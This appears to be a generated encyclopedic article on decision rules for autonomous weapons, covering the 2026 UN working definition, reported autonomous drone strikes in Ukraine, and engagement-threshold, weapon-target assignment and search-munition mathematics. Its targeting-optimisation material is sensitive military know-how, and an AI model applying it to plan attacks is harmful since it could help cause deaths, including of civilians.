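# Decision rules for autonomous weapons under uncertainty and changing objectives

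## Weapons that choose targets without supervision

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used some kinds for decades, including drones that circle over an area until an enemy radar switches on and then attack it, and ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones use cameras and machine-learning software to recognise vehicles, buildings or people by their appearance. All of them follow a decision rule, a procedure that uses sensor data to choose an action such as attacking, looking again, holding fire or aborting.

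People set an autonomous weapon's decision rule before launch. If they can watch the weapon and stop it, they can make up for a bad rule. In unsupervised operation, no human can watch, correct or stop the weapon, either by design or because the radio link has been lost. The rule then has to cope with whatever the weapon encounters and keep matching what commanders want for as long as the weapon is active. Decision theorists, operations researchers, lawyers and, more recently, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) have each worked on parts of this problem.

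### The definition of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, mostly using a definition close to the one above, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls the common one. On 4 September 2026, a UN group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a report with its own working definition. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Paragraph 25 of the report covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the whole is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, called this wording a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous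 Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

The word "capable" affects which weapons paragraph 25 covers. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the states had understood it to mean that a weapon is covered because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. An automatic United Nations transcript records his remarks. On that reading, a ship's gun with an automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon even when the crew fires it by hand.

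The states also had to settle how much a human must choose before a weapon falls outside the definition. The definition covers a weapon that a commander sends to look for tanks, because the commander has chosen only a category and the weapon selects the tank. It does not cover a weapon sent against a particular tank formation that the commander's staff have already found, because the commander has then chosen what the text calls a "specific group of targets". Several delegations disliked this exclusion. In the debate of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland's delegate called it a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would have required a human to pick every member of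 the group. The chair kept his word order and explained it, but he put no limit on how old the human choice may be. The lack of a limit hardly matters for a missile with a two-minute flight, but it could decide whether the definition applies to a drone that loiters for hours.

Sari found another gap in the phrase "operating together". The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, had required a "functionally integrated" combination, meaning roughly that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The adopted wording is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a possible target, a computer elsewhere checks it and a third machine fires, the machines that make up the "weapon" can change from one attack to the next. SIPRI read an earlier draft as excluding AI decision-support systems, software that recommends targets to a human. But if anything that can supply information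 for an autonomous attack may be part of the weapon, some of that software could now be included.

Paragraph 25 is not legally binding. The chair called it a working characterization, and Turkey's delegate accepted it as purely descriptive, on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had endorsed the July draft of the paragraph as a workable foundation but objected that nothing in the wider text banned weapons that target people.

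### Who can still stop the weapon

A weapon's capabilities are distinct from how closely people supervise it. Under the closest supervision, which military writers call a human "in the loop", a person approves each attack. Most AI-assisted drones in the war in Ukraine have worked this way. An operator picks the target, and machine vision locks onto it for the last stretch of the flight, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

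In unsupervised operation, a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself and nobody can break off the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon still selects and attacks by itself, but somebody watches and can intervene, as when a crew switches its ship's defensive gun to automatic. How useful this is depends on the time available. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view ten kilometres away arrives in about 33 seconds, and a sailor has to notice a mistake, understand it and act on it within that time.

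A weapon can lose human supervision in mid-flight. If jamming cuts the link to a drone whose operator was supposed to confirm each attack, its designers must have decided whether it holds fire or carries on alone. Gerald Mako pointed out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that an attack without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, so investigators have little evidence of what the weapon detected or why it struck.

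### One engagement, step by step

*Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes Harpy, an Israeli drone built to destroy radars. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any radar is, and it orbits there while it searches for radar signals.

An engagement begins when Harpy's receiver detects a radar emission. The onboard computer classifies the signal by comparing it with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. If the match is good but not perfect, an immediate attack may destroy a radar that threatens friendly aircraft, or it may hit something else. Another orbit would provide a second reading, but it would use fuel and give the radar's crew time to switch it off. Harpy dives on a confirmed match and aborts if the radar stops emitting.

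People give the weapon an objective, a target profile and an engagement threshold in advance. The objective is what they have set it to achieve, including its target types, priorities and limits. Here, it is to destroy hostile air-defence radars in a given area. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, defines a target profile as the "set of conditions under which such a system will apply force". For Harpy, that means a signal that resembles one in the library. Under the rule, the weapon attacks if the probability of a valid target is above the engagement threshold.

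A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it is considered to be. A designer might give ten points for a destroyed enemy radar, minus one for a wasted drone and minus a thousand for a strike on a civilian airport's radar. The weapon can then use probabilities to calculate each option's average score, called its expected utility, and compare the options. Harpy does not need such a table. According to Sari, people set the confidence that a match requires, and the weapon attacks once the match reaches it. This threshold still implies a judgement about how bad different errors are, even if nobody writes it down. Someone who demands 95 percent confidence where a colleague would accept 60 treats a false engagement, an attack on something that was not a valid target, as worse relative to missing a radar than the colleague does.

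A constraint is a limit that may not be traded against any gain. If the edge of Harpy's search area is a constraint, no signal from beyond it justifies an attack, however strong the signal or valuable the radar. A good enough target would outweigh a mere penalty for attacking beyond the edge. The December 2025 draft of the UN text listed several limits that could be treated as constraints, including the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The drafters also wanted to prevent weapons from significantly changing their mission parameters without human intervention.

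### Why the rules are simple

Real onboard rules tend to be much closer to "if the match is good enough, attack" than to a careful weighing of possible outcomes, partly because there is so little time. In the missile example, a defensive gun has 33 seconds to detect the missile, track it, fire, and fire again if the first burst misses.

Limited computing power also restricts what these weapons can do. A headquarters planning an air strike has analysts, databases and several stages of review, most of which cannot fit in a drone. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) argued that such weapons will continue to have far less processing capacity than a deployed headquarters, and that for the foreseeable future they should therefore perform only tasks near the end of the targeting process, such as matching an object to a profile. Humans would already have done the rest,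 including deciding which kinds of object are lawful targets. If jamming cuts a drone's link, it cannot use a larger computer elsewhere, so everything its decision rule needs must be on board at launch.

Rules with fewer inputs are easier to test. If a rule depends on three readings, each with ten possible levels, engineers can test all thousand cases. With ten such readings, there are ten billion cases. The July draft of the UN report would have required adequate predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, together with tests in realistic and variable environments, and the ICRC treated these requirements as essential for meaningful human control. A short rule with few inputs is far more likely to meet them, because an officer can say in advance what will trigger it.

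With machine learning, a rule like "attack if the match exceeds 0.9" is still one line, but nearly all the complexity is in how a neural network trained on thousands of pictures calculates the match. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), called many AI-enabled weapons black boxes whose choices people can neither fully predict nor explain in advance. That goes somewhat too far for a drone that only matches images against a fixed list, since its operators know the list, even if they don't know everything the network will identify as an item on it.

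### From the sea mine to the camera drone

The oldest autonomous weapons have almost no decision rule. A contact mine at sea explodes when a hull presses against it, regardless of the ship's flag, cargo or crew. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) counts land mines among autonomous weapons because, once somebody has armed them, a trigger sets them off without further human action. It is debatable whether a mine "identifies" or "selects" anything in the sense of paragraph 25.

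The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for close-in ship defence that entered service in 1980, searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, without operator input during the cycle. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari stressed that navies and armies have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Even a crude target profile leads to few mistakes in those settings, because very little that flies fast and straight at a warship is harmless.

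Harpy has less of that protection, because it searches for targets over an area its operators may know little about. Its target profile is still reliable, since an emission that matches a hostile air-defence radar usually comes from one. A match is weaker evidence with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided weapon. Its software learns what a type of target looks like before the strike and compares this with the camera image. In the Lieber Institute piece, Sari described the visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. A mobile rocket launcher is a military objective, but the camera shows the outline of a large vehicle with something on its back, and Sari gave an ice-cream van as an example of what the software might mistake for one.

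AI-guided drones may use a decision rule no more elaborate than Harpy's, but their target profiles are now based on appearance, and they can be used in towns. In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warned that the limits on where, and against what, armed forces use these weapons are loosening. Two cases from the war in Ukraine involve such drones, and in both the evidence about what happened is better than the evidence about the rule the drones followed.

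### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, published on 10 June 2026, reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who runs the drone maker Aero Center. He described a one-time test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, then switched on what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal reported that in this mode the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Pilots later flew ordinary drones over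 the area to see what had happened, and the count came to "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Nearly all of this account comes from one man, who makes drones for a living. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and officially it fields no weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. However, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing such systems in Crimea, which makes an earlier trial easier to believe. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test around the middle of 2024, and SOFX puts it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023.

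Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered. The software must still have had some profile that picked out vehicles and people from the landscape, because otherwise the drones would have attacked trees. Nobody has published that profile, the engagement threshold, or any evidence that the drones could tell a soldier from a civilian or a fighting soldier from a wounded one. The people who planned the test probably relied entirely on the choice of area to avoid attacking the wrong targets. They believed that any person or vehicle inside it was Russian, and set the drones to attack whatever the detector recognised.

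The results are consistent with this reading but do not confirm it. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, the other seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have missed, hit the same truck, or dived on things that were not targets. The later flight could show what was on the ground, but could hardly show how each drone had classified what it attacked.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

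The evidence in the Russian case includes wreckage. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), citing the New York Times investigation, reported that one drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, and the fragments killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these are the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system.

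Meduza gives the fullest account of the physical evidence. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian model shaped like a small aeroplane. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. These small computers cost a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resale markets do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The Russians had not encrypted the software, so Ukrainian experts could examine the object-recognition code and the stored terrain images, which would let a drone stay on course without a link. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, mentioned in her headline that the code was readable. The experts said it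 showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

These findings come from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones from the attack, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, the absence of both antennas and radio signals is strong evidence that nobody was steering. It is much weaker evidence of how the drone selected its target. According to Meduza, the Ukrainian side believes that an operator programs a flight to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that on the approach the drone picks out an object of a type it has learned, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz states as fact that the operators had programmed this drone to destroy propane tanks. The code makes that plausible, but a list of recognisable objects does not show which of them the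 operators had chosen for this flight, what threshold they had set or what the drone was to do if it found no tank.

The deaths also do not show that the drone mistook people for a target. By every account, it failed to clear a building. The three people died because they were close to where it came down. If its rule was to fly to the station and attack the tanks, the classification may have worked as its makers intended, or the drone may have crashed before it classified anything. It is unknown whether the rule contained anything about bystanders, such as a constraint against attacking with people nearby. The reported findings from the code concern only things to recognise and attack.

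The drone may not meet the definition adopted two months later. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote that its operators "selected a target category, not a victim". If that category was propane tanks and the drone was left to find one, paragraph 25 applies. But the operators also chose the site, so a state that wanted to keep such a drone outside the definition could argue that its personnel had themselves determined a specific group of targets, the tanks at one named petrol station. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, a state could not make that argument about the Bakhmut drones, because their operators chose only an area.

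## Choosing by expected utility

The standard way to set an engagement threshold like Harpy's is to take the action with the greatest expected utility. Fox and Krause (1991), in *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems*, quoted this rule from the statistician Dennis Lindley before criticising it. For an autonomous weapon, people choose the utilities before launch, and the onboard software supplies most of the probabilities.

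### The engagement threshold

Suppose a weapon has detected an object, and $p$ is the probability that the object is a valid target. Hitting a valid target gains $B$, hitting anything else costs $H$, and holding fire scores 0. The expected utility of attacking is then $pB - (1-p)H$. Attacking beats holding fire when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If $B$ is 1 and $H$ is 9, the engagement threshold is 0.90. At a probability of 0.95, an attack scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, so the rule calls for attacking. At 0.85, it scores 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, so the rule calls for holding fire.

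The threshold depends only on the ratio of $H$ to $B$, so anyone who knows the threshold can calculate the ratio. A threshold of 95 percent implies that a false engagement is 19 times as bad as a hit is good, while 60 percent implies 1.5 times. The two colleagues who disagreed about Harpy's threshold therefore differ by a factor of more than twelve in how heavily they weigh a false engagement against a hit, which is much less obvious from the percentages.

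The threshold also changes with the target's value. An enemy radar matters a great deal while friendly aircraft are in the air, and less once they have landed. If $B$ falls from 1 to 0.25 and $H$ stays at 9, the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.973. A weapon with working sensors and correct arithmetic would still attack at a probability of 0.92 if it kept the old threshold, although the attack's expected utility under the new values is about −0.49.

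Scoring inaction as 0 suits Harpy, which loses little by letting a radar go, but not a gun defending a ship, where a missile that isn't fired at may sink the ship. If failing to fire at a valid target has a loss of $M$, the threshold becomes $H/(H+B+M)$. With $M$ at 90 and the other numbers as before, the threshold drops to 0.09, so the gun should fire even when the object is probably not a missile. This is one reason the same navy can reasonably accept a low threshold for one weapon and require near-certainty for another.

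All of this assumes that the probabilities are right, which they often are not, and that $H$ can be given a numerical value, which is disputed when $H$ includes harm to civilians.

### The value of a second look

At 0.85 the weapon holds fire under this rule, but it may have a better option. Suppose it can take a second look that is correct 90 percent of the time, whether or not the object is a valid target. The weapon then attacks only if the second look identifies the object as a valid target.

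The probability that the object is a valid target and the look confirms it is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. The probability that it is not valid and the look wrongly approves it is 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. The expected utility of looking first is therefore 0.765 × 1 − 0.015 × 9 = 0.63, compared with 0 for holding fire and −0.50 for attacking at once. After a positive look, the probability that the target is valid is 0.765/0.78, or about 0.98, well above the threshold. After a negative look, it is about 0.39, so the weapon holds fire.

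A look is worth taking only if its result could change what the weapon does. With these numbers, an object with a starting probability below 0.50 stays under the threshold even after a positive look, and one that starts above about 0.988 stays over it even after a negative look. A free second look therefore replaces the single threshold with two, so that the weapon holds fire below 0.50, attacks above about 0.988, and looks again in between.

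Taking another look usually has a drawback, as with Harpy's extra orbit. For an object at 0.95, an immediate attack is worth 0.50 and a look followed by a decision is worth 0.81. If the target may disappear during the look, waiting is better as long as the chance of losing it is below about 38 percent. For a ship's gun with a few seconds left, the loss from delay can easily exceed the value of the information.

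The calculation also assumes that errors in the second look are independent of errors in the first. A camera that mistakes an ice-cream van for a rocket launcher will probably do so again from the same angle in the same light. If the second look always repeated the first, it would add no information, and the best available score would go back to 0.

### Several weapons and several targets

When a crew has several interceptors and several missiles are coming in, somebody or something must decide which interceptor goes where. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its usual form, each target $j$ has a value $V_j$, and weapon $i$ destroys it with probability $p_{ij}$. The aim is to minimise the value expected to survive:

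$$\min \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that every weapon sent to the target fails.

Suppose two weapons each hit with probability 0.5, and two targets are worth 10 and 6. Sending one weapon at each target leaves an expected value of 5 + 3 = 8. Sending both at the more valuable target leaves 2.5 + 6 = 8.5, which is worse. The first weapon sent at that target removes 5, but the second removes only 2.5, and it would have removed 3 from the other target. Sending both weapons at the first target is better only if that target is worth more than 12.

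Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, showed that linear programming usually gives a close approximation to the best assignment. denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling (1959), in *On Optimum Target Assignments*, gave an easily computed method for the special case where the weapons are interchangeable. The planner can send each weapon in turn to the target where it removes the most value.

That shortcut can fail badly when the weapons differ. Suppose two targets are worth 10 points each. Weapon A destroys the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. For weapon B, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the biggest gain first assigns A to the first target. B can then add at most 1 point, by attacking the second, so the expected surviving value is 10. Swapping the weapons reduces it to 4.

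A planner may have to consider a great many combinations to be sure of the best answer. Twenty weapons and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶ assignments. In 1986 S. P. Lloyd and H. S. Witsenhausen proved the problem NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the problem's size in the worst case. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs paper on American missile defence, cited this as its reason for using rules of thumb.

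The problem's worst-case difficulty turned out to be a poor predictor of its usual difficulty. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours, and handled 10,000 targets and 10,000 weapons on a laptop. Their method chooses among groups of weapons that could be assigned to one target. It starts with a few groups and adds another only when a calculation shows that it could improve the plan, so it never has to list them all.

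*On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method on an ordinary desktop computer. It took about half a second with 400 weapons and 400 targets, and about 22 seconds with 5,000 of each. With 7,500 weapons and 5,000 targets, it took nearly twenty minutes, because there are many more ways to assign more than one weapon to the same target. In much smaller battles, with a few dozen interceptors, computing time is no longer a good reason to settle for a rough answer, at least where the defender has something like a desktop computer and a shared picture of the targets.

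### Checking between shots

The same two weapons do better if the second fires only after the result of the first is known. The first fires at the target worth 10. If it succeeds, the second fires at the target worth 6, leaving an expected value of 3. If it fails, the second fires at the first target again, leaving 5 + 6 = 11. The average surviving value is 7, compared with 8 when both fire at once.

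Pytlak and colleagues tested this policy, known as shoot-look-shoot, over three rounds. With 400 weapons against 400 targets, a single salvo left targets worth about 2,460 points, while three rounds with checks left targets worth about 1,270 to 1,330. Roughly 40 targets survived either way, but those left after three rounds were worth less because the checks freed weapons to go back for valuable targets that the first shots had missed.

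With 20 weapons against 80 targets, the checks made almost no difference. So few weapons can at best hit the most valuable targets once each, and learning that a target survived seldom changes where the next weapon should go. The same condition limited the second look. The simulation also favored checking, because every check was correct and no new targets arrived between rounds.

### What the assignment formula leaves out

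The standard formula has no term for a false engagement. Pytlak and colleagues place threat assessment and target selection before assignment, so the solver treats every object on its list as a target. Their version also requires each weapon to go to exactly one target, so the solver cannot hold fire and uses every weapon even when hardly anything is left to hit. They remark that nobody fires everything they have, and suggest adding a cost for each weapon used.

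*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) includes such a cost and allows a weapon to stay unassigned. In the two-weapon example, if each weapon cost 4 points, the second would stay on its launcher because it could remove only 3. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats the cost of weapons as a separate objective. This yields a set of plans, none of which can be changed to save more weapons without letting more target value survive. A commander at a headquarters can pick a plan from the set, but for unsupervised operation somebody has to fix the exchange rate between weapon cost and target value before launch.

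A designer could make the solver account for false engagements by replacing each target's value with the expected utility of destroying the object. Suppose an object has a 0.85 chance of being a target, destroying a target has a utility of 10, and destroying anything else has a utility of −90. The object's value is then 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, so the best plan assigns no weapon to it, however many are spare. This works only if the solver is allowed to hold fire. If it had to assign every weapon, it would attack the least bad object even when every object had a negative value.

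Mammadov and colleagues focused mainly on a different problem, that weapons spread over an area may have no central computer. In their method, each weapon platform has information only about its own weapons and the targets it can detect. It calculates how much surviving value its weapon would remove, given what the others have already committed, and bids that amount. The platforms pass bids along until they agree. Earlier auction methods treated a target's worth to each bidder as fixed, so they would value the second weapon in the example at 5 points when it adds only 2.5. Their method also limits radio traffic, which can reveal the platforms' locations. In simulations, it found better assignments than two older methods and used less communication.

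### Missed targets and false engagements

False engagements are central to research on wide-area search munitions, flying weapons that search an area for targets such as vehicles and attack the first object they classify as a target. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002), written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, starts from the fact that such a munition destroys itself when it attacks. A false engagement is therefore a military loss even to someone who doesn't care what it hits, because the munition can no longer find the real target.

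Jacques gave a formula for this. Let $\alpha$ be the number of false attacks that the munition would make per square kilometre if it could keep flying, and let $A$ be the area it searches. If there is one target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the chance that the munition reaches it before wasting itself on something else is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\alpha A}}{\alpha A}$$

For an area of 50 square kilometres, a rate of one false attack per thousand square kilometres gives a 98 percent chance of reaching the target. One per hundred gives 79 percent, and one per ten gives 20 percent. Jacques wrote that earlier analyses had found the false attack rate to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. The rate depends as much on the place as on the sensor. He expected far fewer false attacks when searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near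 a highway intersection.

A stricter sensor setting lowers the rate of false attacks but makes the munition pass over more real targets. In *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) looked for the setting that maximised the probability of attacking a real target while keeping the probability of a false attack below a cap chosen by the mission planner. They did not assign a penalty to a false attack.

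In their first case, one target is hidden among an average of 25 look-alikes. With no cap on false attacks, the best fixed setting recognises a real target 72 percent of the time and mistakes a look-alike for one about 2.5 percent of the time. The munition then attacks the target with probability 0.535 and a look-alike with probability 0.318. Capping the probability of a false attack at 0.20 lowers the probability of attacking the target only to 0.483. The effect of a cap on the probability of attacking the target was very different in their other two cases.

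| Case | Valid and false attacks, no cap | Cap on false attacks | Valid attacks under the cap | Valid attacks lost per false attack avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, anywhere in the area | 0.535 and 0.318 | 0.20 | 0.483 | 0.44 |
| Several scattered targets | 0.793 and 0.161 | 0.10 | 0.711 | 1.3 |
| One target near a known point | 0.615 and 0.385 | 0.20 | 0.057 | 3.0 |

The last column, calculated from Kish and colleagues' results, gives the average number of valid attacks lost for each false attack avoided under each cap. In the first case, a planner should prefer a cap of 0.20 to no cap if a false attack is at least 0.44 times as bad as a valid one is good. In the third case, the same cap makes sense only if a false attack is at least three times as bad as a valid one is good. A fixed cap therefore implies different values in different cases. If the planner instead gives false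 attacks a fixed weight, the values stay the same, but the planner doesn't know how many false attacks to expect.

The drop from 0.615 to 0.057 in the third case comes from a poor choice of search area. The munition spirals outward from the point where the target should be and covers a circle containing nearly 400 look-alikes, although the target is almost certainly near the middle. If it misses the target early on, nearly everything it passes afterwards is a look-alike. With one detection threshold for the whole flight, it can stay under the cap only if the threshold is so strict that it detects almost nothing. Kish and colleagues found that it did far better when the threshold could change during the flight, because it could then search the middle properly and switch off its sensor further out.

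Their first case also shows why a low error rate per object may not be enough. At the start of the flight, only about one object in 26 is the target, so although the sensor mistakes just one look-alike in forty for a target, only about 53 percent of the objects it reports as targets are real ones. Making the sensor stricter raises this figure to at most 80 percent. With $B$ at 1 and $H$ at 9, no fixed setting would give the munition a positive expected utility, and the best decision would be not to launch it. An engagement threshold of 0.90 therefore has to refer to the probability that the object is a valid target, because a match score of 0.90 can correspond to a much lower probability where look-alikes are common.

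### The end of the flight

Without a cap, the best rule becomes less strict as the first two searches go on, until the munition accepts anything that its sensor detects. Kish and colleagues called this a "go for broke" tactic. It arises because the only penalty for a false attack in their objective is losing the chance of finding the target later. Near the end of the flight, hardly any of that chance remains, so $H$ in the threshold formula falls to zero and the threshold does too.

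A designer who left out the harm done by false engagements and then optimised the rule correctly would produce such behaviour without intending to. A cap stops it, as does a value of $H$ that stays constant until the fuel runs out.

In these two cases, a changing threshold improved on a fixed one by at most 3.4 and 3.6 percent. Kish and colleagues doubted that this gain would always justify the extra complexity. An officer may well prefer to give it up for a munition that treats the same object the same way throughout its flight.

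### Confirmation by another munition

Jacques also simulated a second look by a different munition. Two munitions follow the same path, and neither attacks unless both classify the object as a target. Each recognises a real target 80 percent of the time, so if their errors are independent, both recognise it only 64 percent of the time. But the pair makes far fewer false attacks.

Confirmation raised the chance of success from 0.143 to 0.375 when false attacks were frequent, at 0.05 per square kilometre, and each warhead had a 50 percent chance of destroying the target. It lowered the chance of success from 0.723 to 0.703 when false attacks were a tenth as frequent and the warhead worked 80 percent of the time, because it then rejected real targets more often than it prevented attacks on false ones. Jacques counted only whether the munitions destroyed the target, so anyone who also gives weight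 to what a false attack destroys might still want confirmation in the second case.

The errors of two munitions are seldom fully independent. Jacques gave an example with three kinds of look-alike, which fool the sensor 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. On average, a munition wrongly accepts a look-alike 10 percent of the time. But a look-alike that one munition has accepted is more likely to be of the most deceptive kind, so the chance that a second munition will accept it too is 14.5 percent. Jacques recommended that munitions approach from different angles to make their errors less alike.

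### Rules that do not maximise

Few of the weapons described so far calculate an expected utility. A contact mine has a fixed trigger, and Harpy attacks when a match is good enough. Kish and colleagues used a good deal of mathematics to find the best setting, but a munition with a fixed setting would carry only the resulting number, because the maximising is done before launch.

Some weapons might use a priority list, such as launchers first, then radars, then trucks. A list is easy for a commander to write and check, but it ignores the probability that each target is correctly identified and how much the targets differ in value. Suppose engaging a launcher has a utility of 1.1, engaging a radar has a utility of 1, and a false engagement has a utility of −9. A weapon detects a possible launcher with probability 0.91 and a possible radar with probability 0.99. Both probabilities are above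 their thresholds, so a weapon following the list chooses the launcher, which has an expected utility of about 0.19, over the radar, which has an expected utility of 0.90.

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Search munitions satisfice, since they attack the first object they accept. The result can depend on luck, because a munition that meets an acceptable truck before an acceptable launcher will hit the truck. But satisficing requires no information about what lies ahead, and the small gains from a changing threshold suggest that, with a well-chosen standard, it can come close to the best possible rule. Satisficing did badly in the third search because the chance of finding the target changed so much along the route.

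Fox and Krause, who worked on medical software, described a comparison that also favours simple rules. Researchers built two systems to diagnose about 400 patients with one of five stomach and bowel conditions. One calculated probabilities from the symptoms. The other used rules without numbers, such as "an elderly patient who has lost weight may have cancer". Both were right about 70 percent of the time, but the simple rules needed only half the symptom data. But the comparison counted correct diagnoses, and a weapon designer must consider which errors a rule makes. Two rules that are each right 70 percent of the time could differ greatly in how often they attack the wrong target.

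Husain and Porter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, argued for maximisation in unmanned combat aircraft because an aircraft on a long mission meets more combinations of threats, weather and targets than designers could imagine or write rules for. They proposed a neural network trained to choose sequences of actions that score highly on a utility function representing the goals of the mission. The network could add targets to its own list. They admitted that it may be impossible to guarantee what a learning system will do, so they added a constraint, a filter after the network that blocks any action outside fixed limits.

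The design was a proposal, and Husain's company, SparkCognition, was an AI business. Even if somebody built the aircraft, it might not calculate utilities in flight. Training adjusts a network until its actions tend to score well. The finished network may then turn sensor readings directly into actions, much as a munition stores a threshold but not the mathematics used to set it.

### The utility function behind the choices

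A weapon can behave as if it maximised expected utility without calculating one. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the underlying theorem in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns choices between gambles, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
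- Transitivity: a chooser that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third gamble.

If a chooser's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The chooser does not need to know this function or calculate with it.

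For a weapon with a threshold of 0.90, the function is easy to find. If a valid hit is worth 1 and a false engagement 0, holding fire must be worth 0.90, because attacking and holding fire have equal expected utility at the threshold. The theorem allows adding a constant to all the values or multiplying them all by a positive number, since neither changes a choice. Subtracting 0.90 from each value and multiplying by ten makes a valid hit worth 1, a false engagement −9 and holding fire 0. The threshold was originally derived from these values, though the weapon does not contain them.

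An interceptor that violated transitivity by preferring missile X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X could keep turning from one to the next until its fuel ran out. A sensible rule can more easily break the other conditions. Under a strict priority list, any chance of hitting a launcher, however small, outranks a certain hit on a radar. This violates continuity, so no ordinary utility function can represent it. The same is true of a constraint that no gain can outweigh, because breaking it would have to carry an infinite penalty, and a threshold below 1 always implies a finite one.

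The cap in Kish and colleagues' work can violate the independence condition. Suppose a flight plan offers a 70 percent chance of a valid attack and a 21 percent chance of a false one. Under a cap of 20 percent, the planner must reject it and keep the munition on the ground. If a coin toss instead decides between flying the plan and staying on the ground, the chance of a false attack falls to 10.5 percent, which is within the cap. The planner should then prefer the toss to staying on the ground, even though half the time it leads to the plan the planner just rejected. Someone who thinks the cap expresses a sound principle may take this example as an objection to the independence condition. The example also shows that a cap on the risk of a whole flight does not settle whether any particular attack is acceptable.

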